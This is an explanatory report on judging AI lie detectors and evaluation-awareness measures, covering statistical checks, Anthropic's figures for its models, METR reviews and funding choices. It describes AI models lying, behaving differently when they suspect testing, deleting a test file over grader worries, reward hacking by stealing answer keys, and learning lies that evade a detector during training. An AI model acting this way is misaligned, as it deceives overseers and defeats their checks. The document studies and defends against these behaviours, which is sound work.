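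That is a large improvement, but the better auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some other model has a motive of this kind, and that an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%.$$

The clean audit barely changes the estimated chance that the model is lying. Without a test of the audit method on a model organism, the reader couldn't tell how weak this evidence is.

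The way researchers score such a test also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grading rubric so that an auditor could win with evidence from internals as well as from training data, because the old rubric gave too little credit for evidence from internals. They finalised the new rubric before applying it to all runs. But the change favours auditors who can read internals, so an outsider should ask for the scores under both rubrics.

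A blind test would be more convincing. The developer could train ten copies of the target model to deny having a certain goal, give only five of them that goal, and not tell the evaluator which five. The evaluator fits its probe to each copy using ordinary factual lies, then says which five are lying. There are 252 ways to pick five copies out of ten, so random guessing would identify all five only 0.4% of the time.

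### Setting the threshold and trying unfamiliar lies

If the evaluator chooses a threshold that flags ten of 1,000 ordinary replies, the false positive rate on those replies is 1% by construction. The evaluator has to check a second batch to see whether that rate holds. The honest replies should also resemble the test conversations. A threshold set on recipes and coding help may flag a large share of honest replies in a drama about blackmail because drama is new to the probe. The best comparison uses replies from the same scenario with the reason to lie removed.

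The evaluator can test how well the probe detects unfamiliar kinds of lies by holding back one kind at a time. With five kinds, such as false trivia, denied sabotage, concealed instructions, flattery and feigned inability, it trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats this for each kind. It should report every result. If the catch rates are 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 15%, a reader who sees only the 76% average can't tell that the probe misses most lies of one kind.

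This limits what a clean result can support. An evaluator can reasonably say that the probe found no sign of the model concealing its instructions if the probe detected lies of that kind without having been trained on them. A clean result never justifies the broader claim that the model doesn't lie.

### How many queries a claim needs

Developers usually limit how many conversations an evaluator can run, and this limits how precise any claim can be. If the detector flags a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ replies, a standard 95% interval for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

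$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Test result | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flags in 1,000 honest replies | 1% false positives | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| No flags in 300 honest replies | 0% false positives | Below about 1% |
| 95 of 100 known lies caught | 95% caught | 89% to 98% |
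| 19 of 20 known lies caught | 95% caught | 76% to 99% |

For the second row, if the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flags in 300 honest replies would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more with roughly 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.5% would still fit the data. As a rule of thumb, seeing no flags in *n* honest replies puts the rate below 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 honest replies with no flags.

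These intervals assume that the replies are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the 1,000 honest replies are ten replies to each of 100 prompts, and the flags for replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The interval for the false positive rate then widens to between 0.3% and 3.1%. An evaluator who can collect only a fixed number of replies should use more prompts rather than repeat the same ones.

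The same uncertainty affects the 30 flags in 1,000 replies. Some of the flags are false alarms, and the probe has missed some lies. Correcting for both gives

$$\text{share of lies} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{0.95 - 0.01} \approx 2.1\%,$$

or about 21 lies. If the false positive rate is really 0.5%, the estimate rises to 26 lies, and if it is 1.8%, it falls to 13. A bigger sample of honest replies would narrow this range.

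A single flagged reply is harder to judge, because the chance that it is a lie depends on how common lies are. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, the same probe would catch 95 of them but also flag 99 honest replies, so about half its flags would be correct. If only 10 are lies, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. An evaluator who publishes a single flagged reply as proof of lying needs other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning.

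### Reading Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview

A reader who has only the developer's account can't run these tests, but can check whether the developer did. Anthropic's reports are good for practicing this because the company publishes more white-box results about its own models than most companies do. The reports concern evaluation awareness, which raises the same difficulty as lying because the researchers want to know something the model hasn't said.

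An earlier section quoted two figures from Apollo Research (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, 0.8% for stated awareness of being tested and 6.5% for unstated awareness. Anthropic describes in the system card how it produced such figures. Before the release, it ran automated audits, in which an AI investigator steered conversations with the model through invented scenarios. It removed transcripts in which the scenario told the model about testing or monitoring. In each remaining turn, it took the activation at one token, the colon after the word "Assistant", used a verbalizer to turn it into text, and graded the text for signs that the model suspected a test. In 83.0% of turns, neither the activation nor the reply showed any sign of suspicion. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unstated. Apollo's two figures add up to 7.3%, and the other 0.3% is probably turns where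 the suspicion appeared in both the activation and the reply.

The figure depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic found no unstated awareness in 71.3% of conversations, so about 29% had at least some. It also found some in more than half of complete investigations, which can each contain many conversations, though it thinks this is partly because some investigations end with an open discussion of the test. The same readings could therefore be reported as 6.5%, 29% or "most". The treatment of ambiguous turns could change the figure further, because they outnumber the clear cases.

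Anthropic ran a control on 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns in total. The verbalizer showed awareness in seven turns, or 0.3%. That is far below 6.5% and is good evidence that the tool responds to something about the audits. But the coding sessions are calmer than the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. An outsider would want a control drawn from real conversations about danger or distress.

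The attempts at confirmation were weaker. Anthropic built a separate probe for evaluation awareness and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. Anthropic then published four examples that both methods had flagged, counting the probe's top 5% of readings as flags. Even if the methods were unrelated, they would both flag about 33 of every 10,000 turns, because the verbalizer would flag about 650 and the probe would flag 5% of those by chance. The four examples illustrate agreement, but an outsider would need the total number of agreements to know whether the methods agree more often than chance would predict.

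In another case, the model deleted a test file, and over many tokens the verbalizer described worry about a grader. A sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grader awareness. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected the sparse autoencoder was too limited to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but if researchers count agreement as evidence for a tool and attribute disagreement to the other tool's flaws, the comparison can never produce evidence against the first tool. A developer should say beforehand which result would make it doubt the tool.

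The steering experiment had better controls. Anthropic suppressed three directions in the activations that relate to being tested or watched, and compared the effects with those of suppressing random directions. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so applying the result to the released version requires assuming that it would react the same way.

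### What the 16% figure measures

Anthropic has also reported signs of unstated awareness in 16% of cases for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a single evaluation that checks whether the model takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while it writes code. The model never stated any suspicion in that evaluation. Because the model and the test are different, the 16% is not an update of the 6.5%. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 is 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and less than 1% on real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

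The counting rule is different too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the autoencoder describe the activation at each, and marked the whole transcript as aware if any one description mentioned a test. They call this rule arbitrary, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. If each token had the same independent chance *q* of a flag, the share of flagged transcripts would be

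$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}.$$

A share of 16% corresponds to *q* of about 0.35%. With the same *q*, checking ten tokens would flag 3% of transcripts, and checking 200 would flag 50%. These numbers are rough because real tokens aren't independent, but a reader still shouldn't treat 16% as the share of conversations in which the model suspected something. Comparing the evaluation with real use, using the same rule for both, is much more informative.

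A small control set leaves some doubt about how often the tool raises false alarms. It flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The tool had apparently reacted to the topic, just as some lie detectors react to talk of deception. The researchers treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 13%. The tool flagged users' conversations at a far lower rate, so the upper end is unlikely for ordinary use.

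On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the autoencoder detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. The model's own statements gave the researchers one of their few approximate checks on the method, and it missed cases. They suspect that 50 tokens out of several thousand were too few to include the passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Yet even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations and conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

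| Result | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated awareness in 6.5% of Mythos Preview's audit turns | The unit, the token chosen, the control and the printed examples | The activations, the grading and the choice of transcripts to remove |
| Signs of awareness in 16% of Opus 4.6's destructive-coding transcripts | The counting rule, the grader's instructions, and the method itself on open-weight models, for which Anthropic released code and trained autoencoders | That the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 describes its activations accurately, and that the transcripts are typical |
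| More misbehaviour in Mythos Preview when steering suppresses awareness | The use of random directions as a control, and the size of the effect | The recordings, the scoring, and that the final model would behave like the early one |

An outsider with ordinary access can also write similar scenarios, run them on the public model and ask it afterwards whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that such a question might also track the model's belief. They prefer autoencoders because the question prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. If the scenarios that Anthropic found most suspicious also produced the most suspicion in the outsider's test, that would still help support Anthropic's result.

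### What an outside review adds

Anthropic doesn't publish everything it knows about its models' safety. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR saw enough and could say what it thought.

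Five days later, METR published a review done under an earlier and much lighter arrangement, without the access that Anthropic had just announced. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

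METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This last finding is the most useful for judging a white-box result, because the published examples had given too favourable a picture and nobody outside could have known this without seeing the others.

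Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In its account of autoencoders, Anthropic also warns that the tool's errors could extend to claims about a model's reasoning, which are harder to verify than claims about the text. The company tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, and it considers autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. This caution is credible because Anthropic knows the tools better than outside evaluators do and has reason to want them to work. Outside evaluators should therefore treat a flag from such a tool as a reason to investigate, and should give little weight to the absence of one.

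Reviews with better access can still be constrained. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This specific disagreement is more useful to a reader than a general statement that the evidence was inadequate.

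METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report was unusually open about the pressures on a reviewer. Each of the four participating companies could withdraw without the public being told, until it approved the use of its information. METR contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers of any review should look for a similar account of the pressures on the reviewer. AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff, which would make such pressures easier to spot.

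### What to request from the developer

Before believing a developer's claim that its detector found no lying, an outsider should ask for:

- The probe's training data, or at least its categories and a random sample. This shows which kinds of lie the probe had seen, and whether the honest examples differed from the lies in some easier way, such as length or tone.
- Every score, with its label, for the honest replies, the known lies and the test conversations. An outsider can then try other thresholds and calculate the intervals.
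- Control probes. A probe trained on the same activations with shuffled labels should do no better than chance. Probes for roleplay or for the topic of deception show whether the lie detector is really responding to one of those.
- Failed attempts, including every layer, training set and type of detector that the developer tried and dropped.
- Raw examples, both flagged and unflagged, which the outsider picks at random. If 40 out of 50 flagged replies turn out on inspection to be lies, then between 67% and 89% of all flags are probably correct.
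- The exact model version and the exact system tested. Three days after publishing Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, the company corrected it to make clear that its attack tests had covered one key component of its monitoring system, and not the whole system.
- An account of which signals played any part in training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* draws attention to the company's disclosure that training had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. A text judge that reads this reasoning deserves less trust as a result.

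Developers are least likely to volunteer their failed attempts, although these can change the meaning of a result completely. Suppose a team tries 50 probes that have learned nothing, and tests each on 20 lies and 20 honest replies. The AUROC of a useless probe averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{20 + 20 + 1}{12 \times 20 \times 20}} \approx 0.09.$$

The best of 50 independent tries will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71. A team that published only this probe would appear to have a modest but real detector. The effect is usually smaller in practice because probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar mistakes. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the probe on one set of conversations and reporting its score on another set that has been used only once.

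A developer may refuse some of these requests for good reasons. Raw examples, for instance, can contain customers' data or instructions for an attack. A reviewer with access could then inspect the examples and report how many they checked, how they chose them and how often the detector was wrong. If the developer refuses that too, the claim may still be true, but an outsider has no more reason to believe it than any other statement a company makes about its own product.

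### Keeping a detector undisclosed

A detector loses much of its value as evidence if a model has been trained against it. Dubach raises this concern in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* about rewarding models for activations that merely look harmless. The same concern gives an evaluator a reason not to tell the developer exactly how its detector works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defends similar secrecy for test questions.

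A developer can bias a white-box result without intending any harm. Suppose it has 20 equally honest versions of a model, runs the evaluator's probe on 300 replies from each, and releases the version with the fewest flags. If the probe flags 3% of replies on average, the released version will typically have only about four flags, or 1.3%. It would look less than half as deceptive as the average version, purely by luck. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the probe private and running it only once, on the version the developer has already chosen.

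If the detector is secret, nobody else can check it for mistakes the way Cooney and colleagues checked the Apollo probe. A developer whose model fails a secret test can't easily contest the result or fix the problem. Secrecy also conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's call for openness about methods.

An evaluator can reduce these drawbacks by keeping only part of the detector secret. It could publish the general recipe and its error rates on open-weight models, while withholding the probe's coefficients, the exact follow-up question and the test conversations. Before the run, it could publish a hash of the withheld files, so that it can't replace them unnoticed after seeing the results. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could check the files for mistakes. The developer should still receive the flagged replies, since it needs them to investigate and can judge for itself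 whether they are lies. Once the evaluator has built a replacement, it can publish the old detector in full, and anyone can check the files against the hash.

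## Judging who gains from detection research

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend on AI lie detection. Developers are almost the only ones who can run a white-box detector on closed models, so they would be the first to use whatever the money produced. They could also easily have paid for the research themselves, so the foundation may reasonably worry that it would be subsidizing some of the world's richest companies.

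This could happen in two ways. Developers might have done the same work anyway, so the grant saves them money and changes little else. Or the benefits might stay inside the companies, as better products or as test results that no outsider can check.

### The case that it is a subsidy

Published research reaches developers without any effort from the funder. Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini's probes cites Apollo Research's deception probes among the work that turned probing from a diagnostic tool into a way of monitoring models. Google can use such work freely and owes outsiders no access in return.

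Detectors can also improve products, since a coding agent that cheats less is both safer and easier to sell. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut, such as stealing the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a training run when cheating starts, and to find and repair the faulty tasks that encourage it.

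At least one developer values this kind of expertise enough to have considered paying billions of dollars for it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire, an interpretability firm, several times last summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A company that considers spending that much on interpretability does not need a foundation to fund better probes for it.

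*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that companies spend on safety until more spending stops making commercial sense. If a charity does some of that work for them, they can spend less, and the total hardly changes. The Hugging Face incident raised the amount companies want to spend, so according to the post, funding research that a lab might produce itself within a couple of months is much less useful.

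The post also argues that visible incidents serve as warnings that make governments and the public take AI risk seriously. Research that prevents small incidents may therefore also reduce the pressure for rules that would prevent large ones. The post presents this as a simplified model and exempts some work, including ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties.

The argument about spending applies well to a probe that stops coding agents from faking test results, because customers complain about that, but less well to a detector for hidden goals that cause no trouble until much later. The argument about warning signs is really a reason to want outsiders to have detectors. If a developer finds a lying model and quietly retrains it, nobody else learns of the problem. An outside evaluator who publishes the same finding creates a warning sign before the model has hurt anyone.

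### Who pays now

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has the most relevant programme. In 2026 it invited proposals for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models, with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. It wants methods that outperform baselines that have no access to the weights, and says that good results could lead to a much larger investment. A method that fails this test would also be informative, since evaluators could stop negotiating for internals they don't need.

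Schmidt Sciences, along with Amazon Web Services, also supported the lie-detection contest that Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the prize pool was $50,000 and every team had to release its code under a licence that lets anyone use it, including developers. Schmidt Sciences favoured a contest because detectors would have to find deception that their builders did not know about in advance.

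Larger funding programmes cover detection among other topics. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a 2025 call for technical safety research, including research on probes for monitoring models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) helped fund infrastructure by giving Northeastern University $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric.

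Developers also contribute funding. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), totals £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. The fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes projects ranging from economics to the mathematics of training, so lie detection may get only a small part of the money. A similar round is unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

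Developers pay for some of the public research they benefit from, but they contribute little. OpenAI's £5.6 million is well under 1% of the price it reportedly considered for Goodfire. Outside researchers also need access to the activations inside developers' models, which only the developers can give. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees credits for using frontier models through their ordinary interfaces, but these cover only prompts and replies.

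### Four replies

#### Safer models benefit everyone

FAR.AI makes this case in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, which warns of a model that has learned to deceive. The model lies during testing, is released, and then does something harmful, such as poisoning the data used to train later models. With a reliable detector, the developer could catch the lies during testing, change the training and test again. Alignment would become an ordinary experimental problem, in which one undetected failure would not necessarily end the chance to try again. This would also benefit people who never see the detector's results.

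The benefit depends on how the developer uses the detector. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI reports that training a model against a lie detector can make it either honest or evasive. One training method, GRPO, scores each of the model's replies and gives the highest scores to lies that escape the detector, so the model learns directly which lies work. Another method, DPO, gives the model only one pair of replies per question to learn from, which makes it harder for the model to discover how to fool the detector. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model also helped keep models honest.

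FAR.AI is more optimistic about ordinary training, in which nobody rewards the model for a good probe score. It expects probes to be harder for models to evade than text monitors, partly because suppressing existing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities. That may be right, but the public can't tell which kind of training a developer used, so people still have to rely on the developer to use the detector well.

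#### Published methods work on open-weight models

This reply is the best supported. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs, and its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. Goodfire didn't need any developer's permission to run the tests or publish the results. Research that might help a developer clean up its training runs therefore also gave everyone else unflattering information about three developers' models.

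Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected lies that open-weight models tell about politically sensitive topics. A hospital or government department that runs such a model on its own machines could use a detector too, without being an AI developer or an evaluator. But this reply doesn't apply to closed models, which are the ones behind the subsidy worry.

#### A proven detector strengthens the demand for access

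This is plausible, but there is little sign of it so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues published their strong probe results in October 2026. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, only Goodfire's role clearly involved model internals, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements were probably well advanced by October, so the announcement is a weak test. Before the probe results existed, the European Commission had given itself the power to inspect a model's internal state.

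Research can also weaken the demand for access to model internals, as the July contest may have done by showing how well text-only detectors work. Funders who hope better detectors will lead to access should therefore pay for tests on lies that leave no trace in the text, where access would matter most.

#### Outsiders need the skill before access arrives

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator if it finds nobody qualified, so a shortage of skilled outsiders directly reduces their access. The contest shows that money can build such skill quickly. Two researchers at EleutherAI produced and tested about 290 detector modules in a month, with coding agents doing much of the work. EleutherAI then released its best methods and a test set of 6,168 examples. The contest also shows that few groups are ready, since only 19 of the 30 teams that signed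 up submitted a detector.

Outside evaluators may lose expertise to developers, who can hire the researchers a foundation has trained or buy their company. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, a whole team of interpretability researchers would have moved inside a developer at once. Open code and data remain available to outsiders after such a move, which is a good reason for funders to insist on both.

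### FAR.AI's request for disclosure

In March 2026, FAR.AI also asked developers how they ensure alignment in the later stages of training, and whether they care most about a lie detector's speed, accuracy or false positive rate. It requested evidence of how well their monitoring works at scale and details of the tests they use to measure honesty. It wrote that outside researchers were building evaluations "somewhat blind to what labs already know".

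If developers disclosed which properties of a detector matter to them, researchers could build detectors that developers would adopt, which would mostly help developers. Disclosing monitoring results and honesty tests would do more for outsiders, who could see where a company's own methods fail and focus there.

Anthropic has published white-box figures for evaluation awareness in Claude. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This review is close to what FAR.AI asked for on honesty tests, although it covers only one company.

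Disclosure takes less effort for a developer than giving access and raises fewer security concerns, so it is sensible to ask for it first. But it can't replace access, because the developer still produces the published catch rate itself. FAR.AI's main aim is to get detectors into use. It released its FIBS training data to help bring effective probes to frontier models, and an outside evaluator with access could train probes on the same data.

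### A simple model of the value

A short formula helps to show when the subsidy worry matters:

$$V = D + qE$$

*V* is the total value of a detector to society. *D* is the value from developers' own use of it, including the public benefit of safer models. *E* is the value that outside verification would add, and *q* is the chance that outsiders get the access they need. Outside findings can have effects that a developer's private findings don't. For example, NPR notes that a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for regulation.

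With invented figures of *D* = 4 and *E* = 6, the results are:

| Chance of access, *q* | Value from outside verification, *qE* | Total value, *V* | Share from developers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 40% |

At *q* = 0.1, 87% of the value of detection research depends on developers, so "a gift to developers" correctly describes most of it. But that 87% is not the share developers keep as profit. The research is still worth 4.6, and refusing to fund it would lose that value unless developers paid for it themselves.

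To allow for that possibility, let *s* be the share of an improvement in *D* that developers would have made without the grant. For small changes, the grant then adds about

$$\Delta V \approx (1-s)\,\Delta D + q\,\Delta E + E\,\Delta q.$$

A grant that makes detectors 10% more valuable to everyone raises *D* by 0.4 and *E* by 0.6. At *q* = 0.1, it adds 0.46 if developers would have made none of their own improvement without it, but only 0.16 if they would have made three-quarters of it anyway. An access grant that raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.15 adds 0.30, so it is better if developers would have made more than 40% of their improvement themselves.

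Nobody knows the true figures. But the formula shows that, before paying for a better detector, a funder would need to find out how soon developers would have built it and whether they would have published it.

#### What the formula leaves out

*D* can be negative. A developer with a faulty detector may release a model that it would otherwise hold back, or train the model until its lies no longer show. If *D* is −1 and *E* is still 6, the total is −0.4 at *q* = 0.1 and 2.6 at *q* = 0.6. Detection research could then be harmful while access is rare but beneficial once access is common, because outsiders could catch the mistake.

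The formula also treats *q* as fixed, although the research can change it. A detector that catches lies no other method can catch gives regulators a reason to demand activations. But if developers already run a detector, they may be able to persuade regulators that no further check is necessary, which would make regulators less likely to demand activations.

The value of *q* depends on the model and on who is seeking access. It is already 1 for open-weight models. For closed models, the Commission may get access while university researchers don't. Access is also worth more if the people who get it are allowed to publish.

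Outside checks can also improve developers' own work, because a company that expects someone to rerun its probe has a reason to calibrate it properly and report the versions that failed. Some of what looks like *D* may therefore depend on *q*.

### What a funder could buy

The prices below come from recent programmes where there is one to compare, and are only rough guides.

| Purchase | Rough price | *D* | *E* | *q* |
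|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detectors | $300,000 to $1 million a project | Large rise | Rise, but worth little while *q* is low | Rise if they clearly beat text-only methods |
| Detectors that need less access | About $450,000 a project | Some rise | Some rise | Large rise for simple tests, possible fall for activations |
| Shared model organisms and lie datasets | Up to $27,000 a team | Some rise | Large rise | Small rise |
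| Enclave software | Depends on the developer's systems | Small rise, from better security | Little change | Large rise if a developer agrees to use it |
| Evaluator staff | About $480,000 for six people over four months | Little change | Large rise | Some rise |
| Legal work on access | $200,000 to $2 million a year | Little change | Little change | Large rise if it succeeds |

Of the things a funder could pay for, better detectors are the easiest to criticize as a subsidy to AI companies. A funder can reduce this problem by choosing to study lies that companies have little commercial reason to catch. It could also attach conditions to its support, for example by asking any developer that joins a project to give outside researchers the same activations that its own staff use.

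**Detectors that need less access** let outside evaluators work even when a developer refuses access to model internals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, including one for an Apollo Research project on black-box monitors for scheming agents. Leading developers founded the Forum, an industry body, and it is convenient for them if evaluators need only text. Black-box monitors are still worth having because outsiders can use them today. A funder should ask for results on lies that the text doesn't reveal, so that nobody mistakes these monitors for a full substitute for access to internals.

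**Shared model organisms and datasets** are cheap. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 in computing and another $15,000 on delivery. Teams had to hand over any models they had trained to lie. Nine teams produced datasets, so this funding would have come to at most $243,000. Even with the $50,000 in prizes, the total is less than the smallest grant in Schmidt Sciences' call, although it leaves out the organisers' time and the cost of running the models.

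The quality of datasets matters more than their quantity. One of the contest's two validation sets, Iris, was too easy, and the organisers' basic text judge reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on it. On the other, Notus, the judge was only slightly better than guessing. A funder could require that a good text judge fail on a dataset before paying the final instalment. Other datasets could copy the design of FIBS, in which each lie contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. The labels therefore stay the same whichever model reads the conversation, and an evaluator could use them on a closed model. However, only 5.5% of FIBS examples contain any written reasoning, and most come from artificial situations, so a dataset of realistic conversations with reasoning models would fill a gap.

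**Enclave software** raises *q* by addressing developers' security objections. A grant could pay for recording a closed model's activations in an enclave, which the pilots so far have not done. It would be wise to get a developer's written agreement first, because otherwise the funder may pay for software that no developer will load its weights into.

**Evaluator staff** are needed to produce findings from the access. If each person costs $20,000 a month, the $480,000 in the table would pay for a team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI. Independent funding is particularly useful here because an evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to go easy on it. Having staff available also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find anyone qualified.

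**Legal work on access** could produce a standard contract that names activations, or a detailed case for treating them as part of the "state of the art" under the EU's code. The price range comes from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which covered AI law and policy along with other governance work. Schmidt Sciences' grants can't pay for lobbying or attempts to influence legislation, so funding for building detectors often can't be used to seek the legal right to run them. Companies may respond to advocacy by lobbying harder. The forum post on equilibrium accepts this, but argues that the extra lobbying would at least cost companies money and that the public distrusts them.

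The purchases work better together because the formula multiplies *q* by *E*. Starting from *q* = 0.1 and *E* = 6, doubling *q* adds 0.6 and raising *E* to 9 adds 0.3. Doing both adds 1.2, more than the 0.9 from the separate gains combined, since training evaluators and giving them access each make the other more useful.

At these prices, the foundation could spend $923,000 of its $1 million on nine dataset teams, six evaluators for four months, and a year of legal work at the low end of the range. This would not fund any new detectors, which seems right while developers have strong reasons to build them and outsiders can rarely run them on closed models. If a developer agreed to provide activations, the next grant should go to the software and staff needed to use them, and then to detectors for whatever lies the first tests missed.
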